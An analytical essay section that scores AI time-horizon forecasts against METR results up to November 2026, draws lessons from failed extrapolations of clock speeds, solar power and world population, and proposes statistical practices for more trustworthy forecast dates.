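None of the main dates in these forecasts has arrived, but the trends behind them can already be checked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The table extrapolates from that figure to 20 November 2026, when METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on its new tasks.

| Growth assumed from February 2025 | Horizon in November 2026 |
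|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend: doubling every 212 days | 8 hours |
| Lifland and Jurkovic's median: doubling every 4.5 months | 24 hours |
| The same, with each doubling 10% shorter | 59 hours |
| METR's faster trend since 2024: doubling every 3.5 months | 61 hours |

METR's long-run trend, with horizons doubling every seven months, was too slow and wouldn't have reached 27 hours until December 2027. The new tasks make this conclusion less certain, since METR had already found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, but they would have to exaggerate horizons by a factor of 3.5 for the forecast to be right. Results from the earlier suite also suggest that the trend was too slow. It gave a horizon of about three hours for February 2026, while the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval was 5.3 hours.

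The 4.5-month doubling time did very well on this measure, but Lifland and Jurkovic had applied it to 80% horizons, where it was too fast. Starting from 15 minutes in February 2025, it gives an hour by November, when METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes. Even this failure is uncertain, because METR's alternative success curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, so a reasonable change of curve could make the forecast too slow instead.

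Most of the original forecasts put the superhuman coder at least a year away. The first version of the simpler method gave 2026 as the most likely year, and nobody had reported such a system by early December. This is only weak evidence against that version, because it spread its probability over more than a decade.

### How Cotra's two forecasts fared

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. By March she considered this forecast much too low and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours.

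The new evidence was Opus 4.6's performance. Cotra knew how noisy METR's 12-hour time-horizon estimate was, and gave more weight to the model's results on individual tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months.

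The January forecast nearly matched METR's November figure of 27 hours, while the March revision was almost four times that figure. If growth continued at one doubling every 3.6 months, the figure would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, still inside her January range and well below 100.

The March forecast looks better when judged by its growth rate. Going from 12 hours in early February to 100 hours at the end of December requires doubling about every 3.5 months, almost exactly the rate METR later reported. If the rate was right and the result was still too high, either Opus 4.6's true horizon was well below 12 hours or the new tasks were harder for their length than the old ones. METR's corrections for noise in the human times lower Opus 4.6's horizon to between seven and eight hours, which gives some support to the first explanation. Starting from 7.5 hours, the same rate gives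 60 hours by the end of the year, so the corrections explain only part of the gap.

Cotra's forecast was also about the kind of task in METR's suite at the time, and she doubted that METR could create enough similar tasks to measure such long horizons. The November tasks are a different set, so 27 hours on them might correspond to 15 hours on the old tasks, which would still fit her January range, or to 60 hours, which would be above it. Measuring the horizon of a model such as Opus 4.6 on both sets would show how to convert between them.

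Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. This forecast and Cotra's differ by a factor of well over ten for the same month, but they don't contradict each other because they cover different kinds of tasks. Neither can be checked exactly against METR's 27 hours.

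### Forecasts that proved too slow

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so fast. Kokotajlo had made the same argument in December 2025, when he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Nearly a year later, growth has not slowed.

ryan_greenblatt had moved toward later dates in 2025, after GPT-5 and other releases failed to show unusually fast progress. One of the predictions was that AI would probably not do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. This remains open, and could be close. From Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a doubling every 3.6 months reaches 167 hours around the end of March 2028. Redwood Research's later post, which appeared on the same blog, moved the other way and roughly doubled the probability of fully automated AI research by the end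 of 2028, from around 15% to just under 30%.

According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010, then changed the date to 2040 eleven years later. The project still considers the record of forecasts based on computing power surprisingly good, citing Ray Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 and Shane Legg's even odds by 2028. That assessment is generous, since Moravec's first date was wrong and the dates Kurzweil and Legg gave haven't arrived.

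More recent models of this type assumed slower progress in their inputs than actually occurred. A model by the researcher Tom Davidson originally gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and updating those inputs moves the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Researchers can track these inputs every year, so they could correct the forecast long before the predicted event.

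The AI Futures Project applies the same idea to *AI 2027* by comparing events with the scenario month by month. It put the real pace at about 65% of the scenario's in its first 2026 update and at 70–90% in the next. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the project dropped some older predictions from the second comparison and changed how it scored AI's effect on research. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo also considered a pace of 60%, which would delay it until early 2028.

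## How wrong have extrapolated trends been in other technologies?

Most AI forecasts can't be scored yet, but many other technologies have price records long enough to test extrapolation. Researchers forecast later prices using only the data up to some past year, then compare the forecasts with the actual prices. These tests show how fast errors usually grow. Three badly wrong forecasts, for processor speeds, solar power and world population, show how extrapolation can fail even when the past data are accurate.

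### Forecasting old prices

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a simple forecasting method on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer. They measured progress by unit cost in nearly every case. They took six years of data, forecast every later year on record, then moved the window forward by a year and repeated this. This produced 8,212 forecasts, and they analyzed the 6,391 made no more than 20 years ahead.

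Their method treats progress as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the shocks are random with standard deviation σ. Shocks are permanent in this model, so a shortage that raises this year's price by 10% also raises the forecasts for all later years by 10%. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest price and continues at the average rate of the last m yearly changes. Because yearly changes add up, that average depends only on the first and last prices in the window.

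For a forecast τ years ahead,

variance of the error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, each of which adds σ² to the variance. The τ²/m term comes from the estimated drift, whose error has a variance of σ²/m before the forecaster multiplies it by τ years. With m = 6 and τ = 5, the bracket is 5 + 25/6, or about 9.2, and its square root is about 3. A forecast five years ahead from six past changes therefore has a typical error of about 3σ, or about 30% if σ is 10%.

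| Years ahead | Typical error from 6 past changes | Typical error from 30 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1σ | 1.0σ |
| 5 | 3.0σ | 2.4σ |
| 10 | 5.2σ | 3.7σ |
| 20 | 9.3σ | 5.8σ |

When a forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back, future shocks and the uncertain drift contribute equally to the expected squared error, and beyond that the drift contributes more. The table assumes that the forecaster knows σ. If the forecaster has to estimate σ from the same six changes, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated σ, is multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3), and the five-year figure rises from 3.0 to 3.9.

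Farmer and Lafond's errors grew the further ahead they forecast, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because years of unusually fast progress tended to follow one another. When they let 63% of each shock carry over into the next year, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every forecast length. But they had chosen 63% to produce that match, and their direct estimates from individual technologies averaged only about 25%. Beyond 11 years, costs also fell slightly more slowly than forecast, but few of the records were long enough to test this.

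Forecasts improved when they used more past data. Farmer and Lafond show this for up to 16 yearly changes, and the pattern held up to 35, although only five technologies had records that long. But in AI so far, METR's trend from 2019 onward has underpredicted progress, and shorter, more recent trends have done better.

The sample probably makes technology look more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full records. One of these was nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster couldn't have known in advance which technologies to leave out. About three-quarters of the remaining technologies are chemicals and metals, and many of those records come from a book published in 1972, just before the oil crisis raised the cost of making many of the chemicals. The 6,391 forecasts also overlap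 heavily. Under Farmer and Lafond's counting rule, a 79-year record of American milk production supplies about a fifth of them, although giving every technology equal weight didn't change the main results.

### Do departures from the trend last?

The straight-line interval calculated earlier for a crossing date is based on the assumption that every departure from the trend is temporary. Using a random walk instead, in which every departure is permanent, greatly changes the expected error.

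Suppose there are seven yearly measurements, and the six changes between them have standard deviation σ. If measurement noise causes all of this variation, each measurement has a typical error of σ/√2, because each change contains the errors of two measurements. A straight line fitted to the seven points then predicts the measurement five years ahead with a typical error of 1.3σ. If lasting shocks cause the variation instead, the typical error of the prediction is 3σ.

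The order of the changes helps to separate the two. With measurement noise alone,

change = μ + this year's error − last year's error

An error that makes one measurement too high increases the change leading up to it and reduces the change after it. High changes therefore tend to come before low ones, and the correlation between neighboring changes is −0.5. In a pure random walk it is zero. When both kinds of noise are present,

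correlation = −v / (s² + 2v)

where v is the variance of the measurement noise and s² is the variance of the lasting shocks. A correlation of −0.25, for example, would mean that each kind of noise accounts for half of the variance in the changes.

After excluding eight technologies with unreliable estimates, Farmer and Lafond found positive correlations in 35 of the other 45, and the average estimate implies a correlation of about 0.25. However, many of their figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year produces a correlation of about 0.25 by itself. The data therefore fit lasting shocks much better than pure measurement noise. On average, the random walk also forecast more accurately than a straight line, especially over short periods.

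The AI data series are too short for this test. A correlation estimated from n changes has a standard error of about 1/√n, so it takes about 16 changes to distinguish a correlation of −0.5 from zero. Epoch AI's 13 record-setting models provide only 12, at uneven intervals. Including only record-setting models also rules out any drop in the measured score, which distorts the correlation.

### Time or production?

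*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for predicting the cost of 62 technologies. In each formula, the logarithm of cost is a linear function of one or two other quantities.

| Formula | What cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | All production so far |
| Wright with a lag | All production up to the previous year |
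| Goddard | Production in the current year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | The current year's production and all earlier production |
| Nordhaus | Time and all production so far |

"Moore's law" here means any steady exponential fall in cost, not only the trend in computer chips. Under Wright's law, which goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft costs, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

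Nagy and colleagues fitted each formula to the data before a given year and scored its predictions for later years. They dropped Nordhaus's formula because it fitted the past well but predicted badly, as is typical of formulas with too many parameters for the available data. Wright's law did best over the remaining 37,745 forecast errors, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

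The errors followed a simple rule. If error means the gap between the base-ten logarithms of the predicted and actual cost, then roughly

√error = 0.17 + 0.025 × years ahead

A typical forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty. For electricity from home solar panels, which is harder to predict than most of the technologies, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12. Their forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

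In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested Wright's law on 51 technologies, using yearly changes as Farmer and Lafond had. They gave it the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have, but its errors were still only slightly smaller than those of Moore's law.

This is because total production usually grows at a steady exponential rate. A good or bad year makes little difference to a total built up over decades, so the logarithm of total production rises almost in a straight line over time. For solar panels, that logarithm grew by 0.318 a year, and the logarithm of cost fell by 0.380 for each unit of that growth. Multiplying the two gives a yearly fall of 0.1209 in the logarithm of cost, close to the 0.1213 estimated directly from time.

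The AI Futures Project made a similar change when it replaced calendar time with effective compute. Judging by Lafond and colleagues' results, this will improve forecasts very little while compute grows steadily. It could matter a great deal if investment slows, but the forecaster then has to predict the slowdown too.

### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed, the number of steps it takes per second, doubled about every two years in the 1990s. The semiconductor industry's shared roadmap set targets for future chips. The 1999 edition put clock speeds at 2.1 gigahertz (billion steps per second) in 2001 and 4.15 gigahertz in 2005, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*.

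The 2001 edition was more ambitious, with targets of 5.2 gigahertz in 2005, 11.5 in 2010 and 28.8 in 2016 (Kahng, 2002, *ITRS-2001 Overview*). *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, written when the fastest processors ran slightly above 3 gigahertz, similarly gives an expected speed of 10 gigahertz within five years.

Intel reached a clock speed of 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, and desktop processors still ran at about 4 gigahertz a decade later. The target clock speed for 2016 was about seven times too high.

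Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, had already described the causes in 2002. Each doubling of clock speed had come equally from faster transistors and from dividing operations into shorter steps, but a step can't be shorter than the time a few transistors take to switch and pass on their results. Heat was the other obstacle. Designers could gain speed by lowering the voltage by 15% instead of 30% with each generation of chips, but this used more power.

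The roadmap therefore already assumed that the old rate would slow, to one doubling about every three years until 2010 and every five years after that. A more pessimistic scenario from 2000 assumed one doubling every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. Starting from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001, that scenario gives 3.4 gigahertz in 2005, which is about right, and 12 in 2016, which is three times too high. The targets were also partly requirements for the industry's suppliers, so they weren't pure forecasts.

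The extrapolation failed because the causes of growth had changed, which a longer or cleaner record of past clock speeds wouldn't have revealed. Measurement noise played no part, since engineers know clock speeds almost exactly.

Transistors kept shrinking while clock speeds stalled. Semiconductor Digest notes that by 2001 chip features had reached 130 nanometers, a year ahead of the 1999 roadmap, and that the industry expected to reach 100 nanometers two years early. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip. Someone who measured computing progress by clock speed would have concluded that it had stopped, when it had shifted to adding cores.

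### Official forecasts of solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made the opposite mistake, underestimating solar growth. Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) reports that the agency's outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts of solar power in 2015, when it actually added 50. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the main scenario in the agency's 2018 outlook had yearly additions falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035. They reached 150 gigawatts in 2021 (pv magazine, 2022), and the IEA's 2022 outlook projected a rise to 650 gigawatts by 2030.

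According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, each new outlook started from the latest figure for yearly additions and held it roughly constant. Actual additions tripled between 2015 and 2021, growing about 20% a year. At that rate, a flat forecast is 17% too low after one year and 60% too low after five. Updating the starting point corrects the level but not the growth rate, so the next forecast falls behind in the same way.

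The IEA's solar forecasts were repeatedly too low, which means that the curve was wrong, because random errors would have made some forecasts too high and others too low. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* found a similar fault in the agency's shorter, five-year forecasts for all renewable energy, which showed growth dropping in the first year and then holding steady, while real growth rose every year. *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022) shows how large the corrections eventually became.

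The IEA replies that its long-range scenarios show where current policies lead and are not forecasts. That is a reasonable defense of a scenario for 2035, since governments did adopt new policies, but it explains the errors in the agency's five-year forecasts less well. Private analysts made similar mistakes. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the research firm Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024. The industry installed about 135 gigawatts in 2020.

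Some of the error came from assumptions about costs. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* says the IEA raised its expectations for renewables considerably after updating its assumptions about the cost of financing wind and solar projects. The agency was much better at forecasting slower trends. According to pv magazine, a peer-reviewed study of all its outlooks from 1993 to 2022 found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate.

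Extending the exponential trend in solar power would instead have overestimated its growth. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades and calculated that it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if this continued. On that path, it would have supplied 2–3% by 2021. Its actual share that year was a little over 1%, because it supplied slightly over 3% of electricity, and generating electricity takes about 40% of the world's primary energy. They had presented the calculation only as an illustration and warned that production departs from exponential growth more often than cost does.

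Their method did better on the price of solar panels, which had been falling by about 10% a year. At that rate, prices would fall 63% in ten years, and they fell about 80% in the decade to 2022. The difference is less than one standard error under their formula with correlated shocks.

Solar panel prices also departed temporarily from their trend. They rose in the years before 2009, partly because materials became more expensive. Nagy and colleagues forecast from the fitted line instead of the latest price, so their forecast for the following year was far below that price. Prices then fell steeply. A random-walk forecast would have started from the high price and treated the rise as permanent.

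### World population and 13 November 2026

In 1960 three engineers at the University of Illinois calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958 and fitted a hyperbolic curve:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

A causal argument supported the population formula. Crowding slows growth among animals that compete for food, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might improve its technology and grow faster. Under the formula, each doubling takes about half of the time remaining before the final date.

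The fit was good, with estimates typically differing from the curve by 7%, and the final date had a stated error of only 5.5 years. Von Foerster and colleagues added that they were extending the data by only 4%, because the gap between 1958 and 2026 was so short compared with the whole record. But under their formula, population doubles fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, and infinitely many times between 1958 and the final date.

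For more than three decades, new data seemed to support the formula. The systems scientist Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* in 1987. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and its final date.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
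| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

The formula's failure was visible in the growth rate many years before it was visible in the population level. In 1987 the formula predicted growth of 2.5% a year, but the actual rate was about 1.8%. The population was still above the curve only because it had grown faster than the formula predicted in earlier decades.

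When the forecast's final date came, the world had about 8.3 billion people. Researchers met in Vienna that day for the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* to compare the forecast with the real figures.

*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the formula, which sets no limit on resources. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, instead attributes it to the slowdown in population growth that began in the 1960s, which broke the loop in which more people led to better technology and better technology led to more people. Alexander's explanation fits the history better, because birth rates fell while food and income per person were rising. Women now have slightly more than two children on average, about the number that von Foerster and colleagues recommended for a stable population.

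Better data would not have prevented the mistake. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* uses population estimates up to 2023 and finds that hyperbolic growth began around 1700. Extending that growth gives an infinite population in 2030, only three years from the original date. Errors in the data therefore had little effect on the forecast date, which was wrong because growth stopped following the curve. Hyperbolic fits to AI time horizons could fail for the same reason, and the dates they give are much less stable.

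### What carries over to AI

A forecast interval based on the scatter of past data would have given little warning of any of these three failures. The IEA used the wrong curve, and in the other two cases the causes of growth changed. Measurement noise is a larger problem for AI, where one model's estimated time horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two. But reducing the noise would not prevent either of these other kinds of error.

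Forecasters can know that a cause of growth must run out without knowing when it will. The chip engineers understood the limits on clock speed but expected a much milder slowdown than the one that occurred. Forecasters who expected AI progress to slow as reinforcement learning reached its limits have so far overestimated the slowdown.

Some fast trends have lasted for decades. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 40% a year for 37 years, or roughly a hundred-million-fold. Computer memory became cheaper almost as fast over nearly the same period, and the price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. So steepness alone is no reason to expect an exponential trend to end early. But people remember these examples because the trends lasted. The price of coal has had no long-term trend in 150 years, and for several decades expert forecasts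 of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three.

AI also lacks a fixed unit of measurement. A kilowatt-hour is the same in any year, but television sets improved so much in quality that Farmer and Lafond regard them as a poor case. AI is closer to television sets, since METR's change of tasks in January 2026 shortened an estimated doubling time by a fifth. That kind of error is small in most of the price records, so the error formula doesn't allow for it.

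AI looks fairly ordinary in how erratic its progress is relative to its speed. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were also more erratic, with σ equal to about three-quarters of the average yearly improvement. METR's longest measured horizon grew by about 3.2, 0.7, 2.8 and 3.6 doublings in the four years from March 2022, using the older task suite for the first three years and the current one for the last. The average is 2.6 doublings a year and the standard deviation is 1.3, or half the average.

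These four changes can go into the random-walk formula. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, a one-month horizon was five doublings away, or about two years at the average rate. With m = 4 and τ = 2, the typical error is 1.3 × √3, or 2.3 doublings, which moves the crossing date by about 10 months in either direction. Allowing for the uncertainty in σ, which is estimated from only four changes, raises this to about 18 months.

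Those figures may be too pessimistic, because they treat all of the variation as lasting. If each horizon has an independent measurement error of 0.7 doublings, as in the earlier examples, measurement noise accounts for more than half of the variance in the yearly changes. But the formula also assumes that the average rate of progress stays constant, which was not true of clock speeds or world population.

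## What practice would make forecast dates more trustworthy?

Careful work can reduce measurement noise, but it can't remove process noise or settle which curve is right, so a forecaster has to show how much process noise and the choice of curve add to the uncertainty. The order of the work also matters, because choices made after seeing the results can bias the date.

### Define the threshold and fix the rules

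Some thresholds are ambiguous even without measurement noise. METR (2026) asks whether a three-year time horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. None of METR's tasks involves a back-and-forth with a human, so we can't tell which from its data. METR also reports that revising its task suite in January 2026 showed the importance of defining the range of tasks it wants to measure. A forecaster should therefore specify the kind of task, the success rate, how well the human knows the project, and whether the date refers to public models or to the first model inside a company.

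The forecaster should then choose the first year of data, the rule for including models, the candidate curves and the threshold before calculating a date, so that none of them is picked because it gives a striking result. Changing the starting year alone moved the forecast date for a one-month horizon by almost a year and a half, and Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder moved by about six months when he lowered the threshold. Epoch AI partly followed this practice by choosing six-month predictions as its main test in advance.

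Fixing the rules in advance is easy, but they can go out of date. A forecaster who had committed to a single straight line in early 2024 would have been slow to notice the effect of reasoning models. Forecasters can still change a rule, as long as they show the date under the old rule next to the date under the new one. Readers can then see how much of the change in the forecast came from new data.

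### Re-test old models on every new suite

When a task suite changes, the forecaster needs models measured on both versions to join the two records, and the result can depend heavily on which models are used. In METR's January revision, the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell 57% while GPT-5's rose 55%. Linking the suites through that GPT-4 version alone would therefore give a result almost two doublings away from linking them through GPT-5 alone, or eight months at METR's 131-day doubling time. Using several linking models, spread across the range of ability, reduces this error and also shows whether the new suite changes the slope of the trend.

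Testing one model takes about 1,000 runs. METR says the runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and people have to check suspicious runs. Old models should need less preparation, since METR has already chosen software for them.

Re-testing older models on a new suite works only if the suite keeps some easier tasks, even though those tasks reveal little about the newest models. GPT-2, for example, would fail every long task, so a suite made only of long tasks couldn't measure its ability.

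### Fit tasks, models and trend together

The usual method estimates a horizon for each model and then fits a line to the horizons as if the earlier steps were finished. A joint model estimates everything at once, so an error in a task's length can affect the date. It has four layers:

recorded human time = true task length × error

task difficulty = f(log of true length) + effect of the task's family + the task's own deviation

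log-odds of success = AI's ability − β × task difficulty

AI's ability = trend at its release date + lasting departure

The first layer assigns a larger error to guessed task lengths than to timed ones. A failed human attempt can count as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent on it. As before, the function f converts human time into difficulty for AI.

A program then draws thousands of sets of values that fit the data. Each set has its own task lengths, difficulties, abilities and trend, and therefore its own crossing date. The middle 95% of those dates form the interval.

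Existing work covers different layers of the joint model. Nguyen and Fithian built the second and third, and their model predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's method. They also let the runs of one AI on one task be correlated, so that six matching results don't count as six independent pieces of evidence. Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* adds the trend but treats human times as exact. ErnestScribbler included the errors in human times, which somewhat widened the intervals around the horizons but barely changed the doubling time. The joint model's main benefit is therefore likely to be an interval that better reflects the uncertainty, with little change in the central date.

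The drawbacks are longer computing time and less clarity. Moss skipped a two-line trend partly because the programs take so long to run. METR already does about 300,000 logistic fits to reproduce its results, and it wants a method that people can easily understand. It also says it has too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters per AI model. Nguyen and Fithian address the shortage of tasks by sharing parameters across models.

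Another objection to a joint model is that its scores depend on release dates, whereas METR's horizons don't. The model pulls each AI's estimated ability toward the fitted trend, so a badly chosen curve can distort the scores. The forecaster should also publish abilities estimated without release dates.

### Pull extreme scores toward the trend

A joint model makes this adjustment automatically. A forecaster who has only published horizons can do it by hand, on a logarithmic scale:

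adjusted score = trend + w · (measured score − trend), where w = s² / (s² + v)

Here s² is the variance of real departures from the trend and v is the variance of the measurement noise. If the noise is small, w is close to 1 and the score barely changes. If the noise is large, the score moves most of the way to the trend.

A trend that starts from Claude Opus 4.5's corrected horizon of 4 hours 53 minutes and doubles every 131 days reaches about 7 hours at Claude Opus 4.6's release. The measured horizon of 12 hours is 0.78 doublings higher. METR's interval implies measurement noise with a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. If real departures from the trend have a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, the weight on the new measurement, w, is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.81), or 0.31, and the adjusted horizon is about 8 hours 15 minutes. For a forecaster who starts from the newest model, using the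 adjusted horizon instead of the measured one would move the crossing date ten weeks later.

The adjusted figure is close to the result of METR's SIMEX correction for noisy task lengths. Applying both adjustments in full would correct for some of the noise twice.

The best direct evidence for shrinkage comes from the steepness of the success curves. When METR pulled each model's steepness toward the average, predictions of unseen tasks improved as the pull got stronger and were best when all models shared one value. Nobody has run the same test on horizons and dates. Shrinkage can also hide a real breakthrough until results from later models confirm it, and it depends on s, which is hard to estimate from a short record.

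### Use more models, and treat the ceiling as a limit

Fitting a trend only to record-setting models selects for lucky scores. Forecasters could instead include every main release that competes at the frontier. Epoch AI did this in one version of its test, and its broad conclusions didn't change. Including more models also makes the slope more precise, but each one METR hasn't measured would take a week or two to test.

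Most people want to forecast the best AI rather than the average release. A joint model can estimate the best AI's ability by taking the highest true ability in each of its draws. Unlike the highest measured score, this estimate already accounts for luck.

Weighting each time horizon by the inverse of its variance is better than dropping estimates near the top of the range the tasks can measure. Dropping them would discard the newest evidence and make dates too late if progress has sped up. Inverse-variance weighting keeps them but gives Opus 4.6 less than a third of GPT-5's weight. When a model completes nearly every task, the forecaster can enter only a lower limit, such as "at least eight hours". Neither method requires new data, though a lower limit provides little information about how fast the frontier is moving.

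### Weight several curves and add process noise

If several curves are plausible, the published date should draw on all of them. An expanding-window test can supply the weights:

weight of a curve ∝ starting weight × e^(total log score)

A curve's log score for each later result is the logarithm of the probability it gave that result beforehand. An increase of 0.7 in a curve's total score roughly doubles its weight.

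The scores must come from predictions of later models. The formula would turn the six-point gap between Moss's leave-one-out totals into odds of 400 to 1, which would greatly exaggerate the strength of the evidence about the trend.

Even a proper test is limited, because the AI record is short and success over six months is weak evidence about the next five years. The starting weights will therefore matter a lot, and the forecaster should publish them.

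A forecasting model needs to include process noise (lasting departures from the trend) separately from measurement noise (temporary ones), so that it can treat a real jump in capability as lasting while discounting a lucky score. Since the data can't reliably separate the two kinds of noise, the forecaster should show the forecast date for more than one level of process noise.

### The six-model example, reworked

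In the original example, six models came out over two years, with a threshold five doublings above the line at the last model. The 95% interval for the crossing date ran from 1.1 to 2.7 years after that model. The new version rests on these assumptions:

- The six measured horizons lie exactly on a line rising 3 doublings a year, which keeps the comparison simple.
- Each measurement has an independent error of 0.7 doublings, and the forecaster knows this figure.
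- Lasting shocks have a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings over one year, roughly what remains of the yearly variation in METR's longest horizons after removing that measurement error. The shocks are independent, and their variance grows in proportion to time.
- The second curve bends upward by 0.5 · d², where d is the number of years from the average release date. The third bends downward by the same amount and never reaches the threshold.
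- The line and the upward curve start with 45% of the weight each and the downward curve with 10%, as in Eli Lifland's forecast for *AI 2027*.
- The threshold is exact, and no error favors old models over new ones.

A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, gives the uncertainty. For the straight line, the standard error τ years after the last model is

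√( 0.32 + 0.38τ + 0.51τ² + 0.64τ )

The first three terms come from not knowing the present level and the average pace exactly, and the last comes from future shocks. As before, a date is in the 95% interval if the gap between the threshold and the line, 5 − 3τ, is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

The weights depend on how well each curve predicts the third to sixth models from the ones before them. The line predicts them perfectly because the example puts them on a line. The bent curves miss by 0.2 to 0.5 doublings, but these misses are small compared with the predictions' standard errors of 1.2 to 1.9 doublings, so the scores favor the line over each bent curve by only 1.18 to 1. The final weights are 49% for the line, 42% for the upward curve and 9% for the downward one.

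| Version (years after last model) | Median date | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: measurement noise only | 1.7 | 1.2 to 2.3 | 1.1 to 2.7 |
| Process noise added | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.8 | 0.9 to 4.0 |
| Upward curve added, with 46% of the weight | 1.3 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 0.7 to 3.4 |
| Downward curve added as well | 1.4 | 0.9 to 4.5 | 0.7 to never |

Process noise nearly doubles the width of the 95% interval. The upward curve then moves the median more than four months earlier, and a downward curve with only 9% of the weight removes the interval's upper limit. These dates are when capability is above the threshold, and they would be about two weeks earlier if we counted the first brief crossing instead.

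A single interval leaves out much of this, so the forecaster should publish the chance of crossing the threshold by several dates. With all three curves, the chance is about 20% within one year, 75% within two and 90% within five.

### Divide the uncertainty by source

Readers also need to know which assumptions cause the spread. With the line and the upward curve, process noise accounts for about 43% of the variance in the crossing date, measurement noise for 30% and the choice of curve for 27%. Removing one kind of noise changes the effect of the other, so these shares are averages over the possible orders of removal. The calculation also treats each curve as straight near the threshold.

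The share due to the curve rises to 43% for a threshold ten doublings away, so the forecaster has to state which threshold the division applies to. The division covers only the sources the forecaster has included, and doesn't measure the effect of a poorly chosen set of tasks.

### What to measure next

The cheapest useful step is for METR to release records it already has, including those ErnestScribbler requested to check whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks. METR would need to protect its testers' privacy but wouldn't need to pay for new attempts.

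Re-testing several old models comes next, since it addresses errors that change the slope. After that, METR could time the 26 tasks of eight hours or more whose lengths were guesses in January 2026. By METR's noise estimates, getting two successful attempts on each task would cut the error variance of its length by 72%. If the tasks average 15 hours and half the attempts succeed, this would take 1,560 hours, or $78,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, though experts may charge much more.

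A cheaper method infers human times from the results of AI models. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates each task's difficulty with item response theory and then uses tasks that people have timed to fit

log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

*BRIDGE* can assign a human time to a task that no person has attempted, even without a description of the task. This could help fill gaps among tasks of ordinary length. It is riskier for tasks longer than any in the timed set, because the line has to extend beyond the data, and Nguyen and Fithian found that the relationship is uneven even within METR's range. *BRIDGE* also forecasts from the best model in each two-month window, which brings back the bias toward lucky scores.

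New long tasks cost the most. On the same assumptions, 50 tasks of 32 hours would need 6,400 hours of human work, or at least $320,000, not including the cost of building the tasks. New long tasks are still necessary because better timings can't show how far a model is above the ceiling.

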